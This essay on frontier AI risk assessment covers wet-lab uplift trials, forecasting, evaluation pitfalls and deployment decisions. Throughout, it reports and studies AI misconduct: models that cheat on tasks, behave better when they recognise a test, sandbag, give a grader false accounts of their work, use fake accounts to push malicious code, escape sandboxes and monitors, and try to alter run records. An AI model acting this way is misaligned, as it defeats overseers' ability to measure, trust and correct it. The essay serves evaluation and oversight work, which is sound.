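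Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to measure such a rare outcome well. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

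Other measures tended to favour the models. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among people who had models. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. No experiment can determine whether that is "meaningful" help, the term in OpenAI's threshold, because the answer depends on how much extra danger is tolerable.

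### What the specialists missed

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict what share of each study group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
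|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, although chance could explain some of the gap because there were only 17 of them. Their larger mistake seems to have been greatly overestimating what beginners could do with the internet alone. They expected models to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters expected models to double it.

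An earlier study suggests that biologists may also read too much into a test score. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

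In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The two surveys had different panels and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, it is odd that high scores and similar abilities raised the estimate fivefold in the earlier survey, while a proven fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled it in the later one.

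No ML researchers took part as a group, so the trial cannot show how well they would have predicted the result. It does show what someone relying on test scores would have missed. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

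A biologist could wrongly conclude from the trial that models do not help. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and four hours of training may not have taught them to use the models well. An ML tester would ask what a more skilful user could have achieved, and what newer models could do. The trial's models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. So a laboratory scientist should design the tasks, an ML tester should choose and set up the models, and each should check how the other interprets the result.

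### Likelihood and severity

After measuring uplift, someone still has to estimate how likely the harm is. Parry and colleagues' forecasters disagreed widely about the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Learning the trial's results lowered their median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Splitting the estimate into a chain of smaller ones at least shows where people disagree. In the chain below, the model's effect comes from Active Site's trial, and every other number is invented. The last column shows how the yearly chance of a successful attack changes when one factor moves across its range and the others stay at their best estimates.

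| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Who knows most | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices make a serious attempt this year | 20% | 5–40% | Intelligence analysts | 0.01–0.08% |
| They obtain the materials | 30% | 15–60% | Suppliers and biosecurity officials | 0.02–0.08% |
| They complete the laboratory work without a model | 2% | 0.5–8% | Laboratory scientists | 0.01–0.17% |
| A model multiplies their chance of completing it | 1.4 times | 0.7–2.6 times | Laboratory scientists and ML testers | 0.02–0.08% |
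| The release works | 25% | 10–50% | Defence scientists | 0.02–0.08% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a yearly chance of 0.042%, or about 1 in 2,400. The novices' unaided skill changes the total most, by a factor of 16, while the model's effect changes it by a factor of less than 4. If the company could hire only one more adviser to narrow the range of the total, it should choose a laboratory scientist.

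But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much risk the model adds. Without the model, the chance would be 0.03%, so the model adds 0.012 percentage points. It would add four times as much if it multiplied success by 2.6, or if 8% of novices could do the work unaided. The company therefore needs good estimates of both the multiplier and the unaided success rate, though only the multiplier determines whether the model adds any risk.

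When a different specialist estimates each step in the chain, the combined effect can be missed. Suppose the model also makes the novices 1.4 times as likely to obtain the materials and 1.4 times as likely to release the weapon successfully. Each specialist could truthfully report that the model helps only a little at her step, but together the three effects raise the chance from 0.03% to 0.08%. Someone has to be responsible for the whole chain, and a risk manager can do this without knowing how to train a model.

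A more capable model could make ML expertise matter much more. If it could run automated laboratory equipment well enough to complete the work half the time, the chance of an attack would rise to 0.75%, 25 times the chance without a model. ML testers can best judge how close the next model is to doing this, though laboratory scientists would still have to check that the work was sound.

Severity is mostly a question for epidemiologists and public health officials. If they expect a successful attack to kill 100,000 people, the chain implies an average of 42 deaths a year. Whether the company may accept that risk is a separate decision.

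### Cyber, nuclear and loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into three tiers. For biology and chemistry, Tier 1 covers minor help, and Tiers 2 and 3 match the High and Critical thresholds. Judging the tiers for cyberattacks and loss of control requires different people.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps with known methods of attack | Lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
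| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when heavily prompted | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

Working attackers and defenders are the experts on cyberattacks. They know whether a target is "hardened", the term used in OpenAI's tiers, and whether a technique would still work after a defender notices and responds. They also get quick feedback, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. A second security specialist can check the result by repeating the attack. Evaluators still need ML testers to give the model suitable tools and enough attempts to show its full ability.

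Cyber capability can also undermine the company's control of the model. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. OpenAI's models did escape their isolation in July 2026.

A company cannot complete even the early steps of a nuclear weapons assessment alone, because the necessary expertise is classified. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI therefore treats the area as a subject for research, and says it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help an attacker. Government specialists with security clearances have to identify the bottlenecks and judge the model's answers. The company's ML staff can supply the model and show the specialists how to get the most from it, but may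 never learn exactly what the specialists found.

Loss of control has no domain experts comparable to virologists or weapons designers. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Because the actor in this threat model is the AI model itself, assessing what the actor can do today means examining what earlier models did. The bottlenecks are abilities such as working alone for long periods and evading monitoring. ML researchers come closest to being domain experts because they know how training shapes these abilities and how to test for them.

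But they have few past cases to learn from, and many know little about the arguments for expecting a model to resist control. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself, which it defines more firmly. One sign of the Critical level for those risks is a model that produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. ML researchers at another organisation can check claims about a model's abilities. Security specialists can check claims that a model could not escape, since they have long experience of trusted insiders who turn against an employer.

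OpenAI's remark that its outside domain experts need not be AI experts makes sense for biology and nuclear weapons, but an adviser on loss of control who does not understand ML would have trouble checking the evidence.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), objected to a premise of much of this testing, that safety is a property of the model itself. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. They argued that this premise has led companies to invest heavily in attacking their own models before release, and policymakers to look for a threshold of training computation above which models become dangerous.

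An email asking a colleague to check an attached invoice may be routine or the start of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what is in the attachment. The model that wrote the text may not have access to either fact. If the danger depends on such facts, people who know how criminals work can judge it better than machine learning experts can.

Safety engineers in older fields have long assessed systems in the settings where people use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier AI companies mostly do "upstream" work, which considers what a model might do however it is used. Active Site's trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Models that score very well on biology tests made only a modest difference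 to beginners in a laboratory, so nobody could have judged the size of the threat from the scores.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Deciding which is best takes skill, and a blanket rule against either does not help. Three of OpenAI's five possible grounds for trusting a powerful model describe the model itself: it cannot carry out the harm alone, it applies human values, or it follows instructions that rule out the harm. The other two, effective oversight and limits on what the model can access, describe its surroundings.

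Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for misuse, but even there the model's ability matters, because people can only misuse a model for things it can do. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a tendency to deceive operators would be a property of the model, though the harm would still depend on what the model had access to. An ML expert can establish what a model is able and inclined to do, but to judge how dangerous that is, she usually needs help from someone who knows where people will use it.

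### The cryptography dispute

In late 2026, AI models uncovered a threat that ML researchers could not assess alone. Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any practical amount of time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and were withholding the methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

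Three US agencies had already announced on December 2 that AI companies had made such discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

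Cryptographers can determine whether an attack works, which systems it affects and what resources it requires. Intelligence agencies know which adversaries might use it, and engineers know how long it takes to replace the encryption. ML researchers can estimate how soon another laboratory's model might find the same weaknesses, because they know how much effort their own model needed. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

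Outsiders disagreed about how serious the findings were. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that a widely used form of encryption, P-256, was broken, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

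These accounts may all describe the same finding. Schneier added that cryptographers mean something different by "broken" than most people do. They may use the word for any attack that takes less work than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. A company executive or ML researcher who heard the word could badly misjudge the danger.

There was also a dispute about who should control the research. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause it, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. According to Soghoian, Reuters then reported that the NSA had already shut the research down. The agency had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings.

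The companies' statement did not announce a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), as saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian also opposes telling the companies to stop, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak.

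Another discovery that week shows the value of independent checking. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers, one of which described a new way for a quantum computer to attack the post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of today's main encryption methods. A panel of cryptographers who had seen the results before publication reported that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no conceivable computer could perform.

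No such panel has reported publicly on the withheld weaknesses, so outsiders depend on the companies and the NSA. The agency has the expertise to assess the findings, but because it also spies on foreign communications, it may have reasons both to fix a weakness and to keep it secret.

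## Deployment: judging whether the test evidence can be trusted

Before deploying a model, a company tests whether it can do what a threat model requires and whether the safeguards hold. ML expertise matters most when these tests find no problem, because that result is harder for readers of the test report to check. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that Astra found two unknown security flaws and chained them together while OpenAI was testing it. A security specialist can confirm that those flaws are real without knowing how the model was trained. If Astra had found nothing, readers would have needed ML expertise to judge whether a better test would have found something.

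### What a pass is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its test never raises a false alarm. Of 100 such models, 70 are safe and all of them pass. The number of dangerous models that also pass depends on how often the test detects the danger.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
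|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3 | 70.3 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3 | 73 | 4% |
| 50% | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| None | 30 | 100 | 30% |

The report shows "pass" in every row. The difference between 4% and 18% comes from the catch rate, which a typical reader cannot estimate. An ML tester can make a rough estimate because she knows how such tests go wrong. She can also train some models to have a hidden fault and count how many her colleagues find, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

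Adding tests helps only if they miss dangerous models for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch half of the dangerous models together catch three-quarters, which leaves a 10% chance that a model passing both is dangerous. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 18%. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass a dozen tests by behaving safely only during them, and a lay reader would probably find those results very reassuring.

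### Weak elicitation

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rules. An entry from October 2024 lists several ways the company had fallen short of them. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which takes no expertise to notice. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering, or taking the best of several attempts. Only someone who knows what a proper evaluation includes would notice that lapse, which is more serious because it can hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities to be low. The delay had helped, because the testers used the time to improve their elicitation.

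The number of attempts a test allows can greatly affect the score. Suppose a model writes working attack code one time in five. A test that allows one attempt gives a score of 20%. But an attacker can run the code and try again if it fails. With ten independent attempts, he has an 89% chance of at least one success. A lay reader who sees 20% may not think to ask how many attempts the model had.

It can also be hard to tell whether the model or the testers caused a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety reports, raised this problem about a study in which Claude Opus 5 failed some experiments. He argued in *Claude Opus 5* that what matters is what a smart user can get from the model, and that no smart user would let it sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000 study. He is right if the threat is a skilled person using the model. But when a model works without human help,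 failing to notice that it is wasting time does limit how dangerous it is.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which can include published test questions and their answers. A model that has seen the answers may score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, so the company errs towards caution. But it makes the model look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour, where a high score is reassuring.

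A test might contain 200 situations that tempt a model to deceive its user, half of which have leaked into the training data. If the model behaves well in 98 of the 100 leaked situations but only 80 of the 100 new ones, its reported score is 89%, even though it deceives its user in one in five unfamiliar situations. An ML tester would ask when the situations were written and whether anyone had searched the training data for them. She would also want to see the score on new situations, because she would know that a search for exact copies misses translations and paraphrases.

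A test can also lose its value without a leak if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, because they may fix only what the test measures. This is often called Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on both leaks and Goodharting. A reader who is told that the final version passed should ask how many earlier versions failed the same test and what the developers changed in between.

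### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a pseudonymous researcher, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

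Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own figure was 43%, because Anthropic used interpretability tools and counted only the audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. For three earlier models, that share was between 32% and 36%.

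Neither figure shows how much worse the model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's report on the model and its tests) contains little or no estimate of this.

The missing estimate could change the decision. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, or 1%, and suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000. If five of the ten bad runs are among those 960, the model misbehaves about 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 12.5% of the time (5 of the other 40 runs) when it doesn't. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, the 12.5% rate is the better guide, but a lay reader would see only the 1%.

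Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistent data or odd replies from a simulated tool can give a test away. Testers can also add and remove cues, as peralice did, and measure the difference. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough. Interpretability tools showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

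Even specialists disagree about what the results mean. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of tests. ML expertise is necessary to understand this dispute but has not yet settled it.

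Evaluation awareness can also become an excuse for ignoring bad behaviour. When AISI's researchers recreated the July test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

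### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail a test of dangerous ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because its training led it to avoid the subject, or because it has inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. Someone reading the test report couldn't tell this apart from a real lack of ability.

Sometimes the pattern of answers shows that a model is underperforming on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right. If it gets only 8, it almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 10,000 tests. A lay reader might take the 8 as especially good news. But a model that underperforms more skilfully would aim for 25. In that case, testers can train the model briefly on correct answers to similar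 questions. If its score rises sharply, it probably had the ability all along, since a few examples could hardly have taught it so much.

Testers have also relied on reading the model's reasoning for signs of a plan to fail, which is becoming less dependable. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. Until recently, the limit was a problem that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reported. Recent models are also better at keeping a subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests show that models could hide a plan more easily than before, but not that they want to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the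 technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Safeguards that have faced only weak attacks

Suppose testers report that a filter blocked 99.8% of 10,000 attempts to get dangerous information. An ML specialist would ask where the attempts came from. If the testers used a list of published tricks, the developers may have trained the filter on the same list. A real attacker also sees what the filter blocks and changes his approach. Even without learning anything, he would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 500 attempts if each had an independent 0.2% chance of success.

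The most worrying attack is a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a whole subject. Anthropic is most concerned about ones that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. AISI's experts have found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It is therefore better to report how much skilled effort the safeguards withstood than to report a pass, which means little if the only testers were amateurs with little time.

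It also matters exactly what the testers attacked. Three days after issuing its *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic corrected it to say that experts had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. No outside reader could have discovered this from the original text, however much they knew about machine learning. They would have needed access to the people who ran the test.

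AISI's test of monitoring shows how much the set-up can affect the figures. Researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while an automated monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards turned off, succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But according to 凤凰网, the model refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI left those out. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time, which describes how this model behaved when told to escape. The 45% is the better guide to whether the monitor could stop a model that always tried. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

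Replaying an old attack is a weak test too. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards, as part of its testing procedure, when its models broke into Hugging Face. The company later tested those safeguards and, as Fried quotes it, believes they would have prevented the incident. An ML tester would ask whether the later tests only repeated what the models had done, or let the models look for another way once the first was blocked.

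### Good numbers and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and in a trial that gave some users the new version and others the old one, people seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague complaint and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

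According to OpenAI, the testers were experienced model designers who knew its written rules for model behaviour, and their work also involved judgement and taste. So they had ML expertise, mainly the kind that comes from testing, but here they used something closer to the skill of Kahneman and Klein's neonatal nurses. The testers had talked to many models and could tell that this one was different before they could say why. A good editor or psychotherapist might also have noticed the flattery.

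Seeing why the numbers were misleading took another kind of ML expertise. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so this reward could teach the model to flatter. The trial then measured whether users liked the result, so a more flattering model could do better in both training and the trial. A product manager who read that users preferred the new version would have no reason to worry unless someone told her how OpenAI had trained it.

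The case suggests that a tester's hunch should delay a release long enough for someone to turn the hunch into a test. Here, testers could have given the model a series of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. But the case doesn't show that a hunch should always stop a release. It became famous because the testers were right, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. A company could record its testers' hunches and check later how many were right.

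### When a company cannot rule out danger

When test evidence is uncertain, a developer can change what the tests have to show. Anthropic's rules in 2025 required stricter protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with these protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having determined whether the model needed them. The previous level guarded against opportunistic theft of the model weights. Level 3 had to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not governments, and made it harder to use the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

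Under this rule, experts don't have to settle whether a model is dangerous, because disagreement among them is itself a reason for the protections. The rule also makes some errors less harmful, since testers who know that their elicitation was weak cannot claim to have shown that the model is far below the threshold. But someone with ML expertise still has to notice that the elicitation was weak, or the company will trust a bad test and believe it has ruled the danger out.

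The rule becomes harder to apply as models approach a threshold and the tests no longer distinguish between them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". These included the small staff surveys that METR criticised, but Anthropic did not rely on them alone. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

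OpenAI used similar reasoning about Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some work and slowed the model's development (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it planned to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The August judgement depended more on ML expertise, because OpenAI had to judge what further elicitation might reveal. By September it had evidence, including the two unknown flaws, that security specialists could check.

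### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low". Until mid-2026 it had rated this risk in its models as "very low", and planned tests had supported that rating. Anthropic explained in the system card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, that it had become less certain because its models had accidentally entered other organisations' real-world systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

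In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with "low", but says that Anthropic's decisions about its thresholds ultimately rest on "vibes". For example, Anthropic had teams of specialists work on difficult biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. A risk manager with no ML training could ask the same question, since setting criteria before a test is basic to risk management.

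Settling the disagreement over AI research requires more technical knowledge. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold in Anthropic's rules is a doubling of the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated it as crossed. However, Anthropic specifies that it means progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling progress if, for example, they didn't have enough computers to run their experiments. Deciding which of the two an estimate measures requires someone who knows how AI research works.

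Outside review helps only as much as the reviewers' access allows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report on its models of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. ML experts who have only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot discover a flaw in a test if the report omits it.

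The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before deployment are still necessary but can no longer be the main evidence that a model is safe. It recommends relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing permission to deploy them. These measures help because a model in real use is less likely to treat the situation as a test, but they cannot replace testing where the first failure could be catastrophic.

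### Using AI systems as checkers

Current models write and review research code, so a company could reasonably use them to check its evaluations. They would probably catch many of the errors described here. A board member could give a report to another company's model and ask what is missing, and the answer might well include how many attempts the testers allowed or how they counted refusals. For familiar mistakes, this weakens the argument that the reviewer must be a human ML expert.

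The amount of material also makes AI checkers hard to avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts after its models entered outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to get through the flagged ones.

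An earlier search shows how such a check can fail. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but with only four incidents, a search that catches just half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The designers of the larger search also already knew about these four.

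A worse possibility is that the checker is itself misaligned. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. It warned that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it in this way, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. AISI is also concerned that misaligned AI doing safety research could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect, and it has tested Claude models for a tendency to sabotage such research.

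Some models have already tried to interfere with the evidence. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no sign that they had successfully tampered with it. A model can also mislead a checker with a false account of its work. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's explanations of runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. But the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the model's code. The grader was right, and anyone who had read only the explanations would have wrongly cleared the model.

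A company can reduce these risks by using a checker from a different developer, which is less likely to share the model's faults. It can plant known errors to see how many the checker finds, and have people reread a random sample of the transcripts the checker passed. It can also keep records that the tested model cannot edit. ML experts would then read fewer transcripts and spend more time testing the checkers. They are still needed because a company that uses one AI system to check another has to find out how often the checker is wrong.

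## Deployment: deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once testers have estimated a model's residual risk, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the estimate is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model will help cause a disaster. That estimate is a factual claim that experts can dispute. Whether to accept the risk depends on what the model's benefits are worth, who should bear the danger and who will answer for the outcome.

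A company that releases a model exposes people who have never used it to risk, perhaps in countries where it has no customers, and it has no practical way to ask for their consent. A patient who agrees to an operation, by contrast, accepts the risk personally and also gets the benefit. Public regulators set the limit on acceptable risk from aircraft and nuclear power stations on behalf of the people exposed, but frontier AI companies mostly set their own limits.

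Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce AI's risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standard of caution is "woefully inadequate". Evidence could narrow their disagreement about how dangerous the models are, but they also disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

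### Three committees and one estimate

Suppose the disaster in the estimate would kill 20,000 people. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance then means an average of two deaths a year. Suppose also that everyone expects the model to save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research.

One committee compares 50 lives with two and approves the release. A second committee believes that no company should impose more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing thousands of people who never agreed to it, whatever the benefits to others. It refuses because the estimated risk is 100 times that limit. An ML researcher could not show either committee that it had made a mistake.

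Suppose the testers admit that the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The average number of deaths would then be between 0.2 and 20 a year, so the first committee still approves. Even the lowest figure is ten times the second committee's limit, so that committee still refuses. Another six months of testing would probably change neither decision.

A third committee has a limit of 1 in 5,000. The best estimate is below the limit, but the top of the range is 1 in 1,000, five times the limit, so this committee badly needs ML experts to narrow the range. However, if admitting only vetted laboratories would cut the risk by nine-tenths, the top of the range would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the committee could approve a restricted release without first narrowing the range.

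How much technical expertise a committee needs depends partly on the standard it has chosen for acceptable risk. A committee without a standard cannot tell whether more testing would help.

### OpenAI's rule

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group receives two documents. One describes what the model can do. The other lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The group also considers what other companies have released. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

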